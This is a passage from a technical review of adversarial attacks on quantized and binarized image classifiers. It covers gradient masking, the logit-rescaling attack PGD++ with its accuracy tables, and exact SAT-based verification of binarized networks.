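With 100 steps, this attack reduced the CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original evaluation reported about 13.5% after 40 steps at ε = 0.1, a perturbation limit about three times as large. Tramèr and colleagues expected to need a more careful loss, since an attacker only has to fool two of the three networks, but the simple one was enough. They changed the loss and also increased the number of steps, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

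EMPIR's code already used a surrogate gradient for the rounding, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't need to repair it. The two low-precision networks therefore added very little real robustness. Ensembles had failed like this before. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not much harder to attack than their parts.

### How many bits it takes for masking to stop

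EMPIR and the 2-bit results of Bernhard and colleagues suggest that masking largely disappears at two bits, but the activation function matters too. Lin and colleagues reproduced a 2018 defence by Rakin, Yi and colleagues that combined PGD training with quantized tanh activations. The 2-bit network kept 71% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 62% under transferred PGD, which suggests masking. The full-precision network scored 51% and 66%. When Lin and colleagues replaced tanh with a clipped ReLU, the 2-bit network scored 49% and 59%, so both the sign of masking and the apparent gain in robustness disappeared.

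Robustness may also depend on whether a network is quantized during or after training. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, networks trained with quantization kept 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03, compared with 8.3% for networks quantized after training and 3.2% for full-precision networks. The large gap between the two quantization methods suggests a problem with the gradients, but confirming that would require a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack.

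The same study transferred adversarial patches, small squares that an attacker can fill with any pattern. Two kinds of patch made at full precision fooled a full-precision VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in 87% and 96% of cases, and the 2-bit version in 77% and 49%.

At eight bits, masking of the surrogate gradient seems to be gone. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that read brain signals (EEG) and identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They compared full-precision networks with 8-bit versions, using 20-step PGD with five random restarts. One network, EEGNet, kept 22.8% accuracy at full precision and 22.5% to 22.6% at eight bits. To measure transfer, they used

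$$TE=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{direct}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy of the network under attack. A value of 1 means that transferred examples do as much damage as direct ones. For both architectures they tested, the values between full precision and eight bits were 0.98 to 1.00, and the gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996.

Bernhard and colleagues found the opposite, but the experiments differ in two ways. Rehman and Shafique used 8 bits, which give 256 levels, and they made their 8-bit networks from the trained full-precision ones instead of training them separately. They also ran 8-bit versions on an embedded device, whose predictions matched the simulated ones in 95% to 98% of cases.

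Attacks that estimate gradients from tiny changes in the output can fail even at eight bits. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 results from Costa and Pinto for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. ZOO, one such attack, lowered the full-precision version's accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7% but left the 8-bit version's at 87.5%. But the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, reduced the full-precision version to 7.7% and the 8-bit version to 6.5%.

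Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the problem with a transfer attack. They used 50,000 queries to train a full-precision substitute, then attacked it with PGD at 8/255. The resulting examples reduced the 8-bit classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. They reduced the full-precision version's accuracy almost as much, from 84.8% to 40.2%, although the paper describes the attack's effectiveness as specific to quantized hardware. These results fit a simpler explanation, that both versions are about equally fragile and rounding makes ZOO less effective.

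### The evidence on ternary networks

Published attacks on ternary networks are scarce, and the claim that they are robust rests mostly on analogy with binary networks. Li and colleagues evaluated their ternary networks on accuracy and compression. Bernhard and colleagues described two ways to train ternary weights but tested only networks of one to four bits. Even their 2-bit networks aren't close substitutes for ternary ones, because DoReFa-Net's four weight values (-1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1) don't include zero.

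The analogy offers little support anyway. Li and colleagues' networks have real-valued activations, and in Bernhard and colleagues' tests, networks of that kind with 1-bit or 2-bit weights were no more robust than full-precision ones. It would be surprising if three weight values helped where two and four did not. *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Models with High Efficiency* (2020) compared how much accuracy adversarially trained networks lose on clean and attacked images when their weights become binary.

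Zero weights might still affect robustness, since a connection with zero weight carries no perturbation. If half of a first-layer unit's weights are zero and the rest are ±1, an attacker can shift its sum by only half as much as in a binary network. But the sum also tends to be smaller, and batch normalization rescales it, so the unit isn't necessarily harder to flip.

Rehman and Shafique's pruning experiment indirectly tests whether zero weights make a network more robust. They set half of EEGNet's weights to zero and retrained the rest. Accuracy under direct PGD was 23.6%, close to the original network's 22.8%, although transfer efficiency fell to 0.93–0.96. The zeros changed the direction of the gradients without making the network noticeably more robust. Separately, zero weights can make a network easier to verify.

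The best-known ternary networks are now language models. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes one with ternary weights and 8-bit activations. *Spectra* (2024) evaluates a family of such models on standard question sets, including tests of stereotyping and truthfulness. These tests don't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for a damaging change to the input.

Results from image classifiers are a poor guide to BitNet's robustness, because text consists of discrete tokens, which an attacker can't change by a small ε. BitNet's 8-bit activations also have far more levels than the two-valued activations that made gradient attacks on binarized networks unreliable.

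## Gradient attacks with rescaled logits

Integer programming finds attacks that a surrogate gradient misses, but only on small networks. Gupta and Ajanthan (posted 2020; AAAI 2022) wanted an attack that would work on networks large enough to classify photographs. Their attack, PGD++, is ordinary PGD except that it multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

The study started from the puzzlingly high accuracy of binarized networks under PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, PGD with 20 random restarts reduced a full-precision VGG-16 to 0% accuracy, while the same architecture kept 38% with binary weights and 59% with binary weights and activations. Neither binarized network was adversarially trained, yet the second kept more accuracy than an adversarially trained full-precision ResNet-18, which kept 49% under PGD in the same study.

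The 38% figure is the more surprising of the two because that network has real-valued activations, so the attack doesn't need a surrogate gradient. Bernhard and colleagues had also found that binary weights alone gave no protection. However, they left the first and last layers at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, including the one that produces the logits.

Gupta and Ajanthan's checks for gradient masking on ResNet-18 networks gave mixed results. Two suggested masking, but a larger perturbation budget made PGD more successful. They attributed this to PGD's random first step, which is plausible because a larger random step could move an image to a point where the gradient is usable again. But they used the random step in every attack, so they had no attack without it for comparison.

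### How a confident prediction hides the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker follows is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\psi J,\qquad \psi=(p-y)^\top .$$

$J$ is the network's Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. The error signal $\psi$ is the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ minus the one-hot label $y$. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, every entry of $\psi$ is near zero, which makes the product of $J$ and $\psi$ near zero too.

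Binary weights make this more likely because ±1 is large for a weight. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its inputs, and the Jacobians of the weight-binarized ResNet-18 networks had mean singular values of 16 to 45, compared with 8 at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan believe this stretching inflates the logits. Galloway and colleagues had found unusually large logits in small MNIST networks.

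The remedy is to multiply all the logits by a positive number $\beta$. This changes the softmax temperature but not the predicted class, so any adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original. The gradient becomes $\psi(\beta)\,\beta J$.

For two classes with a logit gap of 10, the correct class's probability falls short of 1 by about 0.000045 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap is 1 and the shortfall is about 0.27. The gradient is proportional to $\beta$ times the shortfall, so it is about 590 times larger at $\beta=0.1$.

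This growth affects PGD because computers round. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so with two classes the growth would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that in 32-bit arithmetic the computed gradient is exactly zero once the top logit leads the second by about 103. Rounding can already remove the correct class's part of the gradient when the gap exceeds about 17.

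With more than two classes, rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. For a correctly classified image with logits $z$, the gradient is

$$\beta\sum_{i\ne y}p_i(\beta)\,\nabla(z_i-z_y),$$

where $y$ is now the correct class. A large $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the runner-up class. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities become equal and the attack pushes toward all the wrong classes at once.

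Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements support the rounding explanation for a ResNet-18 with binary weights. They took the sign of each gradient entry and computed the length of the resulting vector, which is the square root of the number of non-zero entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the maximum is about 55.4. The full-precision network reached this maximum, but the weight-binarized one averaged 43.9. If a gradient is usually either zero everywhere or non-zero everywhere, the gradient was zero for about a fifth of the images. Ordinary PGD left this kind of network with 27% accuracy, so zero gradients could explain most of its apparent robustness.

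Rescaling also lowered the fully binarized ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD, from 8.6% to almost zero. Before rescaling, its sign vectors already had full length, with no zero entries, and its mean singular value was only 1.1. Rescaling must therefore have helped the attack by changing the gradient's direction, either by changing the mix of classes or by restoring the part of the gradient lost to rounding. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute their success to zero entries becoming non-zero, but that explanation fits only the first network.

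Tuning PGD's step size can't replace rescaling the logits, because a zero gradient multiplied by any step size is still zero, and a longer step doesn't correct a wrong direction. In tests of a range of step sizes on ResNet-18 networks, accuracy fell a little in some cases but never reached zero for the binarized networks. Greater numerical precision doesn't help much either. By Yu and Xu's calculation, 64-bit arithmetic only raises the logit gap at which the gradient disappears from 103 to 744.

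### Choosing the scale

When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits of a defensively distilled network by the temperature $T$, they knew which $T$ the defender had used. Nobody chooses a temperature for a binarized network, so the attacker needs a rule for finding $\beta$. Gupta and Ajanthan proposed two such rules.

Network Jacobian scaling sets $\beta$ to the inverse of the Jacobian's mean singular value, estimated from 100 test images. For a mean of 35, $\beta$ is about 0.03. The idea comes from research on training deep networks, where signals travel well in both directions if the singular values are close to 1.

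This first choice of $\beta$ may still leave the error signal too small for some images, so they added a condition: the correct class's probability must fall short of 1 by more than a threshold $\rho$, which they set at 0.01. Let $d$ be the number of classes and $\gamma$ the gap between the highest and lowest logits. No wrong class trails the top one by more than $\gamma$, so the top probability is at most

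$$\frac{1}{1+(d-1)e^{-\beta\gamma}}.$$

Requiring this to be less than $1-\rho$ gives the bound in their Proposition 1:

$$\beta<\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

With ten classes and $\rho=0.01$, $\beta$ must be below $6.8/\gamma$. In the two-class example with a gap of 10, it must be below 0.46.

The second rule, Hessian-norm scaling, avoids having to choose a threshold for each network. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and its norm measures how sharply the gradient changes as the image changes. The rule picks the $\beta$ that makes this norm largest. For a network with ReLU activations, the Hessian is almost everywhere

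$$\beta^2 J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J .$$

The norm is largest at an intermediate $\beta$, because the first factor vanishes when $\beta$ is tiny and the bracket vanishes when $\beta$ is large enough to make $p$ one-hot. With two classes, the norm is proportional to $\beta^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of either class, and it peaks when the rescaled gap is about 2.4. For a gap of 10 before rescaling, the peak is at $\beta=0.24$, where the shortfall is 0.083.

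Gupta and Ajanthan tried 100 values of $\beta$ for each image, then kept the best one for the whole attack. The search takes little compute because $J$ doesn't depend on $\beta$. A one-step attack on ResNet-18 took 0.015 seconds per image without rescaling, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

The argument for the second rule assumes that the network is differentiable. This holds well enough for networks with binary weights and ReLU activations, but sign activations need a surrogate gradient, so the rule is only a heuristic for fully binarized networks.

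The Jacobian may not matter much for the first rule either. In one test, Gupta and Ajanthan chose $\beta$ from the bound alone, and preventing saturation this way was enough to break a weight-binarized ResNet-18. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 9.6% with $\rho=10^{-15}$, 0.04% with $\rho=10^{-9}$, and 0% with $\rho$ of $10^{-5}$ or more.

### Accuracy under the rescaled attack

These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under 20-step PGD at 8/255, before and after rescaling the logits. Each attack started from a single random point, so the VGG-16 accuracies under ordinary PGD are higher than those with 20 restarts. Where the two scaling rules gave different results, the result for the Jacobian rule comes first.

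| Architecture | Binary weights, PGD | Binary weights, PGD++ | Binary weights and activations, PGD | Binary weights and activations, PGD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.98% | 0.00% | 8.57% | 0.03% / 0.04% |
| VGG-16 | 47.32% | 0.00% | 78.01% | 0.01% / 0.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.14% | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.23% / 0.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.11% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 0.10% / 0.18% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 26.86% | 0.00% | not reported | not reported |

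VGG-16 shows the largest change. Its fully binarized version seemed to withstand the attack on 78% of images, but rescaling the logits with a single multiplication reduced that figure to nearly zero. The surrogate gradient must therefore have been good enough to follow for 20 steps once the softmax stopped interfering with it.

Ordinary PGD had already reduced the accuracy of the fully binarized ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to less than 1%, so testing only those two architectures would have shown no sign of robustness.

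The rescaled attacks were less successful with a single step. Rescaled FGSM left the fully binarized networks with 15% to 27% accuracy, compared with 3% to 6% for networks with only binary weights and 5% to 10% for full-precision ones. Under an $L_2$ limit of about 0.47, rescaled PGD left the fully binarized networks with up to 9% accuracy and the full-precision networks with about 1% at most. These figures could mean that the surrogate gives a less accurate direction than a true gradient, or that fully binarized networks are slightly harder to fool.

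On CIFAR-100, the researchers halved the perturbation budget to 4/255. The weight-binarized networks kept 1% to 26% accuracy under ordinary PGD and at most 2.7% under the rescaled attack.

These experiments can't show whether binarized networks are more robust than full-precision ones, because at 8/255 the accuracy of every kind of undefended network falls to roughly zero. A comparison would need smaller perturbation budgets, at which the networks still classify some images correctly. The results do rule out the large advantage that binarized networks had appeared to have under PGD.

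Masking also distorts robustness measures other than attacks, such as CLEVER, which uses sampled gradients to estimate how much an image must change before the network can classify it differently. Rescaling cut the weight-binarized ResNet-18's score from 0.86 to 0.41 with the Jacobian rule and 0.35 with the Hessian rule. The fully binarized ResNet-18's score fell from 0.72 to 0.31 and 0.28, respectively.

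The results are easy to check. Gupta, in *attack bnn*, released the code together with trained full-precision, weight-binarized and fully binarized models.

### Other attacks on the same networks

Rescaling isn't the only way around a saturated softmax. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, replaced the loss itself. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss is

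$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the scale cancels.

They also designed Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

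Gupta and Ajanthan compared PGD++ with Auto-PGD using this loss, and with three other attacks. Square Attack is a random search that needs only the network's output scores. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image.

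| Attack | Binary weights, ResNet-18 | Binary weights, VGG-16 | Fully binarized ResNet-18 | Fully binarized VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 27.0% | 47.3% | 8.6% | 78.0% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 0.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Square Attack | 0.4% | 2.0% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| DeepFool | not reported | not reported | 18.9% | 12.1% |
| Brendel & Bethge | not reported | not reported | 0.8% | 0.1% |
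| PGD++ (Jacobian rule) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

At least one attack that doesn't rescale the logits brings accuracy below 1% on three of the four networks, and Square Attack brings it down to 2% on the fourth. The case against these networks' robustness therefore doesn't depend on one research team's method. The fully binarized VGG-16 has 78% accuracy under PGD but 17% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

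PGD++ was still the strongest attack on every network, and much faster than the Brendel & Bethge attack, which took hours. The comparison may be a little unfair to Auto-PGD, because Gupta and Ajanthan kept the attack settings from their other experiments, which used 20 steps for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein normally ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps.

Yu and Xu suggest that rescaling the logits can work better than the DLR loss, which ignores scale, because the DLR loss uses only a few of the logits. When they limited how many logits the ordinary loss could use on one adversarially trained network, the attack grew stronger as they raised the limit.

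PGD++ also outperformed IProp, an attack that uses integer programming layer by layer. Gupta and Ajanthan followed Khalil and colleagues' protocol on a fully binarized MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units, and PGD++ changed the classification more often than IProp at every budget they tried. Iterated FGSM had done worse than IProp in Khalil and colleagues' tests, so a better gradient attack could outperform IProp even on the small networks that suited integer programming.

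### Adversarially trained binary networks keep some robustness

The results differ when a binarized network has had adversarial training. Gupta and Ajanthan trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD at 8/255. One was full-precision, and the other three had binary weights and real-valued activations, with the weights trained by a different method in each. Gupta and Ajanthan then attacked all four at the same budget.

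| Network | PGD | PGD with β = 0.1 | DeepFool | Brendel & Bethge | PGD++, Jacobian rule | PGD++, Hessian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.7% | 61.3% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| BinaryConnect | 41.3% | 54.2% | 42.7% | 40.1% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| GD-tanh | 42.8% | 56.8% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 42.3% |
| MD-tanh-S | 41.3% | 54.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.8% | 40.7% |

Rescaling lowers these figures by two points at most. The binary networks keep about 39% to 42% accuracy, while their undefended counterparts kept none, so this robustness comes from the training and not from gradient masking. They still trail the full-precision network by roughly five to nine points. None of the three networks has binary activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training works as well for fully binarized networks.

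Here, a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 weakened the attack by 12 to 14 points. Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones. The full-precision one had a mean error signal of 0.23, about 25 times that of an ordinary network, so its softmax wasn't saturated before rescaling. Shrinking its logits further probably weakened the attack by spreading the gradient over all nine wrong classes instead of concentrating it on the easiest one.

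Such networks may need a $\beta$ above 1 instead. The Hessian rule raised the average scale of the full-precision network's Jacobian about twelvefold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 when attacking a defence that gives some training images more weight than others. An evaluator who divides the logits by 10 as a routine precaution could therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

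The accuracy of 39% to 42% might still fall under stronger attacks. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and a fourth attack, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried logit multipliers from 0.1 to 100 on several adversarially trained networks, and found that AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the paper's own defence further than any of the multipliers did.

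*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea, from full-precision networks, of how much lower the accuracy of binary networks might go. For one adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 45.8% under PGD, 43.6% under a rescaled attack and 43.2% under AutoAttack. For another defence, it was 47.1% under the rescaled attack and only 39.8% under AutoAttack. The further drop from the rescaled attack to AutoAttack can be a fraction of a point or several points, depending on the training.

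Gupta and Ajanthan also tried PGD++ during training, where it performed about the same as PGD. They explain that training begins from random weights, through which gradients propagate well, so rescaling adds little.

### When rescaling has no effect

Rescaling the logits doesn't help if the Jacobian $J$ is zero, because $\beta J$ is then zero for every $\beta$. This is the case for the three-neuron network that illustrated integer programming when the attacker uses the hard tanh surrogate. Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge that rescaling can't change any singular value that is zero, but say they didn't encounter this problem in practice. Their near-total success on CIFAR-10 supports that claim for the networks they tested.

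Attacks on other binarized networks don't need rescaling because the networks' gradients aren't masked. Designers of binarized networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add several scaling factors. Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary FGSM and PGD had a 100% success rate against such networks. Similarly, in Galloway and colleagues' MNIST experiments, adding a learned scalar was enough to remove their binary network's apparent resistance to FGSM. The masking seems to depend much more on how a designer controls the size of the logits than on how many values a weight can take.

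Full-precision networks can have the same problem. Croce and Hein found one defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient vanished in almost every pixel, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work. Yu and Xu measured gaps in the thousands between its top two logits. In tests by Yu and colleagues, this network had 81% accuracy on clean images and 79% under 100-step PGD, but 40% after rescaling. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, reports that a ResNet-20 kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack, even though the attack could change every pixel by any amount.

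### Later versions of the attack

Later researchers have mostly refined the rescaling idea. Yu and Xu divide the logits by the gap between the top two, so that the rescaled gap is always 1. PGD++ keeps the scale computed at the start, but Yu and Xu recompute theirs at every step because the gap shrinks as the attack succeeds.

Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed gap of 1 with a calculated one. They looked for the scale that makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. While an image is still correctly classified, this means maximizing $\beta(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the correct class's probability after rescaling. With two classes, the best rescaled gap $t$ satisfies

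$$t=1+e^{-t},$$

which gives about 1.28. The gain over a fixed gap of 1 was small, usually less than 0.2 points. But with 100 steps, their attack came within half a point of AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900, on most of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested. All of these were defended full-precision networks, so it remains to be seen whether recomputing the scale would help against fully binarized networks under FGSM or an $L_2$ limit, where PGD++ left some accuracy.

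Gupta and Ajanthan expected their attack to reveal false robustness in networks with a few more bits too, but they tested only binary ones. Eight-bit networks may have no false robustness to reveal, since Rehman and Shafique found that direct and transferred attacks did equal damage. Two- and four-bit networks are a better target. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* found that they held up better than full-precision networks at small perturbation budgets but lost accuracy more steeply as the budget grew.

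Researchers don't fully agree on whether quantized networks are robust, despite the evidence from PGD++. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues cited that evidence as showing that the robustness of quantized networks was fake. They also cited a study by Vemparala and colleagues that found binarized networks more resilient than both their full-precision baselines and other compressed networks.

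## Exact verification of binarized networks with satisfiability solvers

Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained binary networks kept at least 39% accuracy under every attack they tried, but a stronger attack might lower that figure by an unknown amount. An exact verifier can find the true figure if the network is small enough. Given a network, an image and a perturbation budget, it returns either a perturbation that causes an error or a proof that none exists. The share of test images with a proof is the verifiable accuracy. If the verifier finishes on every image, this is also the network's true robustness at that budget.

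*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines a network $F$ as robust at an image $x$ with correct label $\ell$ if no perturbation $\tau$ with $\|\tau\|\le\varepsilon$ gives $F(x+\tau)\ne\ell$. The definition covers one image at a time, so an evaluator must repeat the check for every test image.

The check uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which searches for true-or-false values of a formula's variables that make the formula true. The verifier writes a formula that is true when an image is within the budget and the network misclassifies it. If the solver finds such values, they describe an adversarial example. If it proves that none exist, the network misclassifies no image within the budget.

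### Counting avoids rounding errors

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks usually assume real-number arithmetic, but the networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) comes to 1. The verifier therefore analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used this difference to build adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust.

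The hidden layers of a binarized network only need to count ones, and the result is exact regardless of the order of counting. Pixel values and batch normalization still introduce real numbers. EEV, the verifier that Jia and Rinard published the same year, rounds pixel values to fixed steps before they reach the network and converts each batch normalization into an integer threshold. The proof then applies to the deployed network, provided that it uses the same steps and thresholds.

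### One neuron as six clauses

Suppose a neuron has weights +1, -1 and +1, its inputs are 0 or 1, and it outputs $y=1$ when $x_1-x_2+x_3\ge1$. Since $\lnot x_2$ (not-$x_2$) equals $1-x_2$, the term $-x_2$ can be written as $\lnot x_2-1$, and the condition becomes

$$x_1+\lnot x_2+x_3\ge2.$$

The neuron outputs 1 when at least two of $x_1$, $\lnot x_2$ and $x_3$ are true.

SAT solvers usually work with clauses. A clause is a list of literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one literal in the list must be true. Six clauses describe this neuron:

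$$\begin{aligned}
&(\lnot y\lor x_1\lor\lnot x_2),\quad(\lnot y\lor x_1\lor x_3),\quad(\lnot y\lor\lnot x_2\lor x_3),\\
&(y\lor\lnot x_1\lor x_2),\quad(y\lor\lnot x_1\lor\lnot x_3),\quad(y\lor x_2\lor\lnot x_3).
\end{aligned}$$

The clauses in the top row apply when $y$ is true. At most one of the three literals can then be false, so every pair must contain a true literal. The clauses in the bottom row make $y$ true whenever any two of the literals are true.

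For a neuron with any number of inputs, the general form is a reified cardinality constraint:

$$y\leftrightarrow\Big(\sum_i l_i\ge b\Big).$$

"Cardinality" refers to counting the true literals $l_i$. "Reified" means that a variable represents whether the count reaches $b$, and the next layer can use that variable as an input. An input with zero weight drops out of the sum, so the same form also covers ternary networks with binary activations.

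Batch normalization only changes the threshold. If it turns the sum $s=x_1-x_2+x_3$ into $0.5s-0.6$, the neuron outputs 1 when $s\ge1.2$. Because $s$ is a whole number, it must be at least 2, so all three literals must be true. A negative multiplier would reverse the inequality.

The method above is impractical for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it needs about $2\times10^{29}$ clauses. Encoders avoid this by adding auxiliary variables. For example, a sequential counter has variables that mean "at least $j$ of the first $i$ literals are true", and its number of clauses grows in proportion to $n\times b$ for $n$ literals and a threshold of $b$.

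### Encoding the budget and the attack

Suppose a pixel has grey level 100 out of 255 and the budget is 2/255. The attacker can choose any level from 98 to 102, which EEV writes as

$$v=98+t_1+t_2+t_3+t_4,$$

where each $t_i$ is 0 or 1. Six different patterns of the $t_i$ would give $v=100$, and a solver might waste time on all of them. EEV adds the clauses $t_i\lor\lnot t_j$ for $i<j$, which force the ones to come first and leave a single pattern for each level. A first-layer neuron can then count these variables in the same way that later neurons count activations.

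Jia and Rinard used much coarser steps for the convolutional networks in their experiments: 0.61 for MNIST and about 16/255 for CIFAR-10, both slightly more than twice the largest budget. They reasoned that differences of that size should not affect a robust network, and found that step size barely affected test accuracy.

On MNIST, this rounding works like the thresholding that Goodfellow and colleagues described. With a step of 0.61, a black pixel rounds to zero until it reaches 0.305, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't change its rounded value, and the solver has to search only the pen strokes and their grey edges. A full-precision network could round its inputs too, so any robustness gained this way doesn't come from binarization.

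The attack succeeds if some wrong class $i$ gets a higher logit than the correct class $c$:

$$\bigvee_{i\ne c}(z_i>z_c).$$

Each comparison between logits also reduces to a count, provided that batch normalization scales all the logits equally. Jia and Rinard imposed that restriction on the last layer and saw no loss of accuracy.

More complicated attack goals need only a few more constraints. For example, if two networks reject any image on which they disagree, an attacker has to make both predict the same wrong class. A SAT solver can use this rule directly, without a smooth loss like the one Tramèr and colleagues used against EMPIR. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, EEV took 0.003 seconds per image to solve this problem. Attacks existed for 17% of images, compared with 22% and 34% for the two networks separately.

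### From the first encodings to EEV

Narodytska and colleagues published the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula. They began with a mixed-integer program much like the one Khalil and colleagues used for attacks, eliminated its real-valued variables and converted the result into clauses. For an MNIST network with five fully connected layers, the solver found an attack or proved none existed for up to 95% of the images they considered. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues looked for calculations that several neurons share, to avoid encoding them repeatedly.

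Verifiers for binarized networks scaled worse than those for real-valued networks. In 2020, Narodytska and others trained networks with more zero weights to make the formulas easier to solve, but they evaluated only fully connected networks with black-and-white inputs.

EEV changes both the solver and the training. A modern SAT solver assigns a trial value to one variable and derives the consequences, a step called propagation. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which assignments caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. If an encoder has spread a neuron over thousands of clauses, the solver has to derive by propagation what it could have found with a simple count.

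Jia and Rinard therefore modified the solver MiniSat to store each neuron as a single constraint and keep running counts of its true and false literals. In the three-input neuron, if $y$ is true and $x_1$ is false, the solver immediately sets $\lnot x_2$ and $x_3$ to true. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true, it sets $y$ to true regardless of $x_2$.

The new solver, MiniSatCS, took an average of 0.002 seconds per image on a small MNIST network, while the original MiniSat took 2.2 seconds with the sequential-counter encoding. On a larger network, the averages were 0.66 and 226 seconds. RoundingSat, a solver that handles sums of 0-or-1 variables directly, averaged 0.05 seconds on the small network and 34 seconds on the larger one.

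### Training networks that are easy to verify

Each zero weight shortens the constraints it would otherwise appear in, and the number of these depends on the layer. The small network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On MNIST, it applies each first-layer filter at 196 positions, so a nonzero weight in that filter adds a literal to 196 constraints, compared with one for a nonzero weight in a fully connected layer.

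For the small MNIST network, ternary sparsification with the usual kind of threshold made 81% of all weights zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number, $M$, which decides whether the weight is zero, while the latent weight $W$ decides only its sign:

$$w=\operatorname{Sign}(W)\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Sign}(M)+1}{2}.$$

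BinMask produced a similar overall share of zeros, 84%, but spread them evenly, with 83% to 92% in each layer. At ε = 0.1, solving took an average of 756 seconds for the ternary network and 0.002 seconds for the masked one. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

The 756 seconds is an average over 40 images, and 540 of those seconds come from six images on which the solver hit its one-hour limit. The median for the ternary network was only 4.3 seconds, still about 2,000 times the masked network's median. The solver proved none of the 40 images safe on the ternary network and about half of them safe on the masked one, so the networks also seem to differ in robustness, even though neither had adversarial training.

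The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, where the average times were 0.27 and 0.003 seconds. On a larger MNIST network, masks alone didn't help, and about 70% of images timed out with either method.

The larger network was slow because its constraints had high thresholds. Jia and Rinard rewrote each constraint in the form "at most $b$ literals are true" and added a penalty to the training loss:

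$$\eta\max(b-5,\,0).$$

A low $b$ helps because the solver can stop counting early. With $b=50$, it needs 51 true literals to show that the constraint is false, but with $b=3$ it needs only four. The table shows the effect on the larger network after adversarial training, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Penalty $\eta$ | MNIST, mean $b$ | MNIST, mean solving time | CIFAR-10, mean $b$ | CIFAR-10, mean solving time |
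|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 123.8 | 206 s |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 3.1 | 0.010 s |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 2.7 | 0.009 s |
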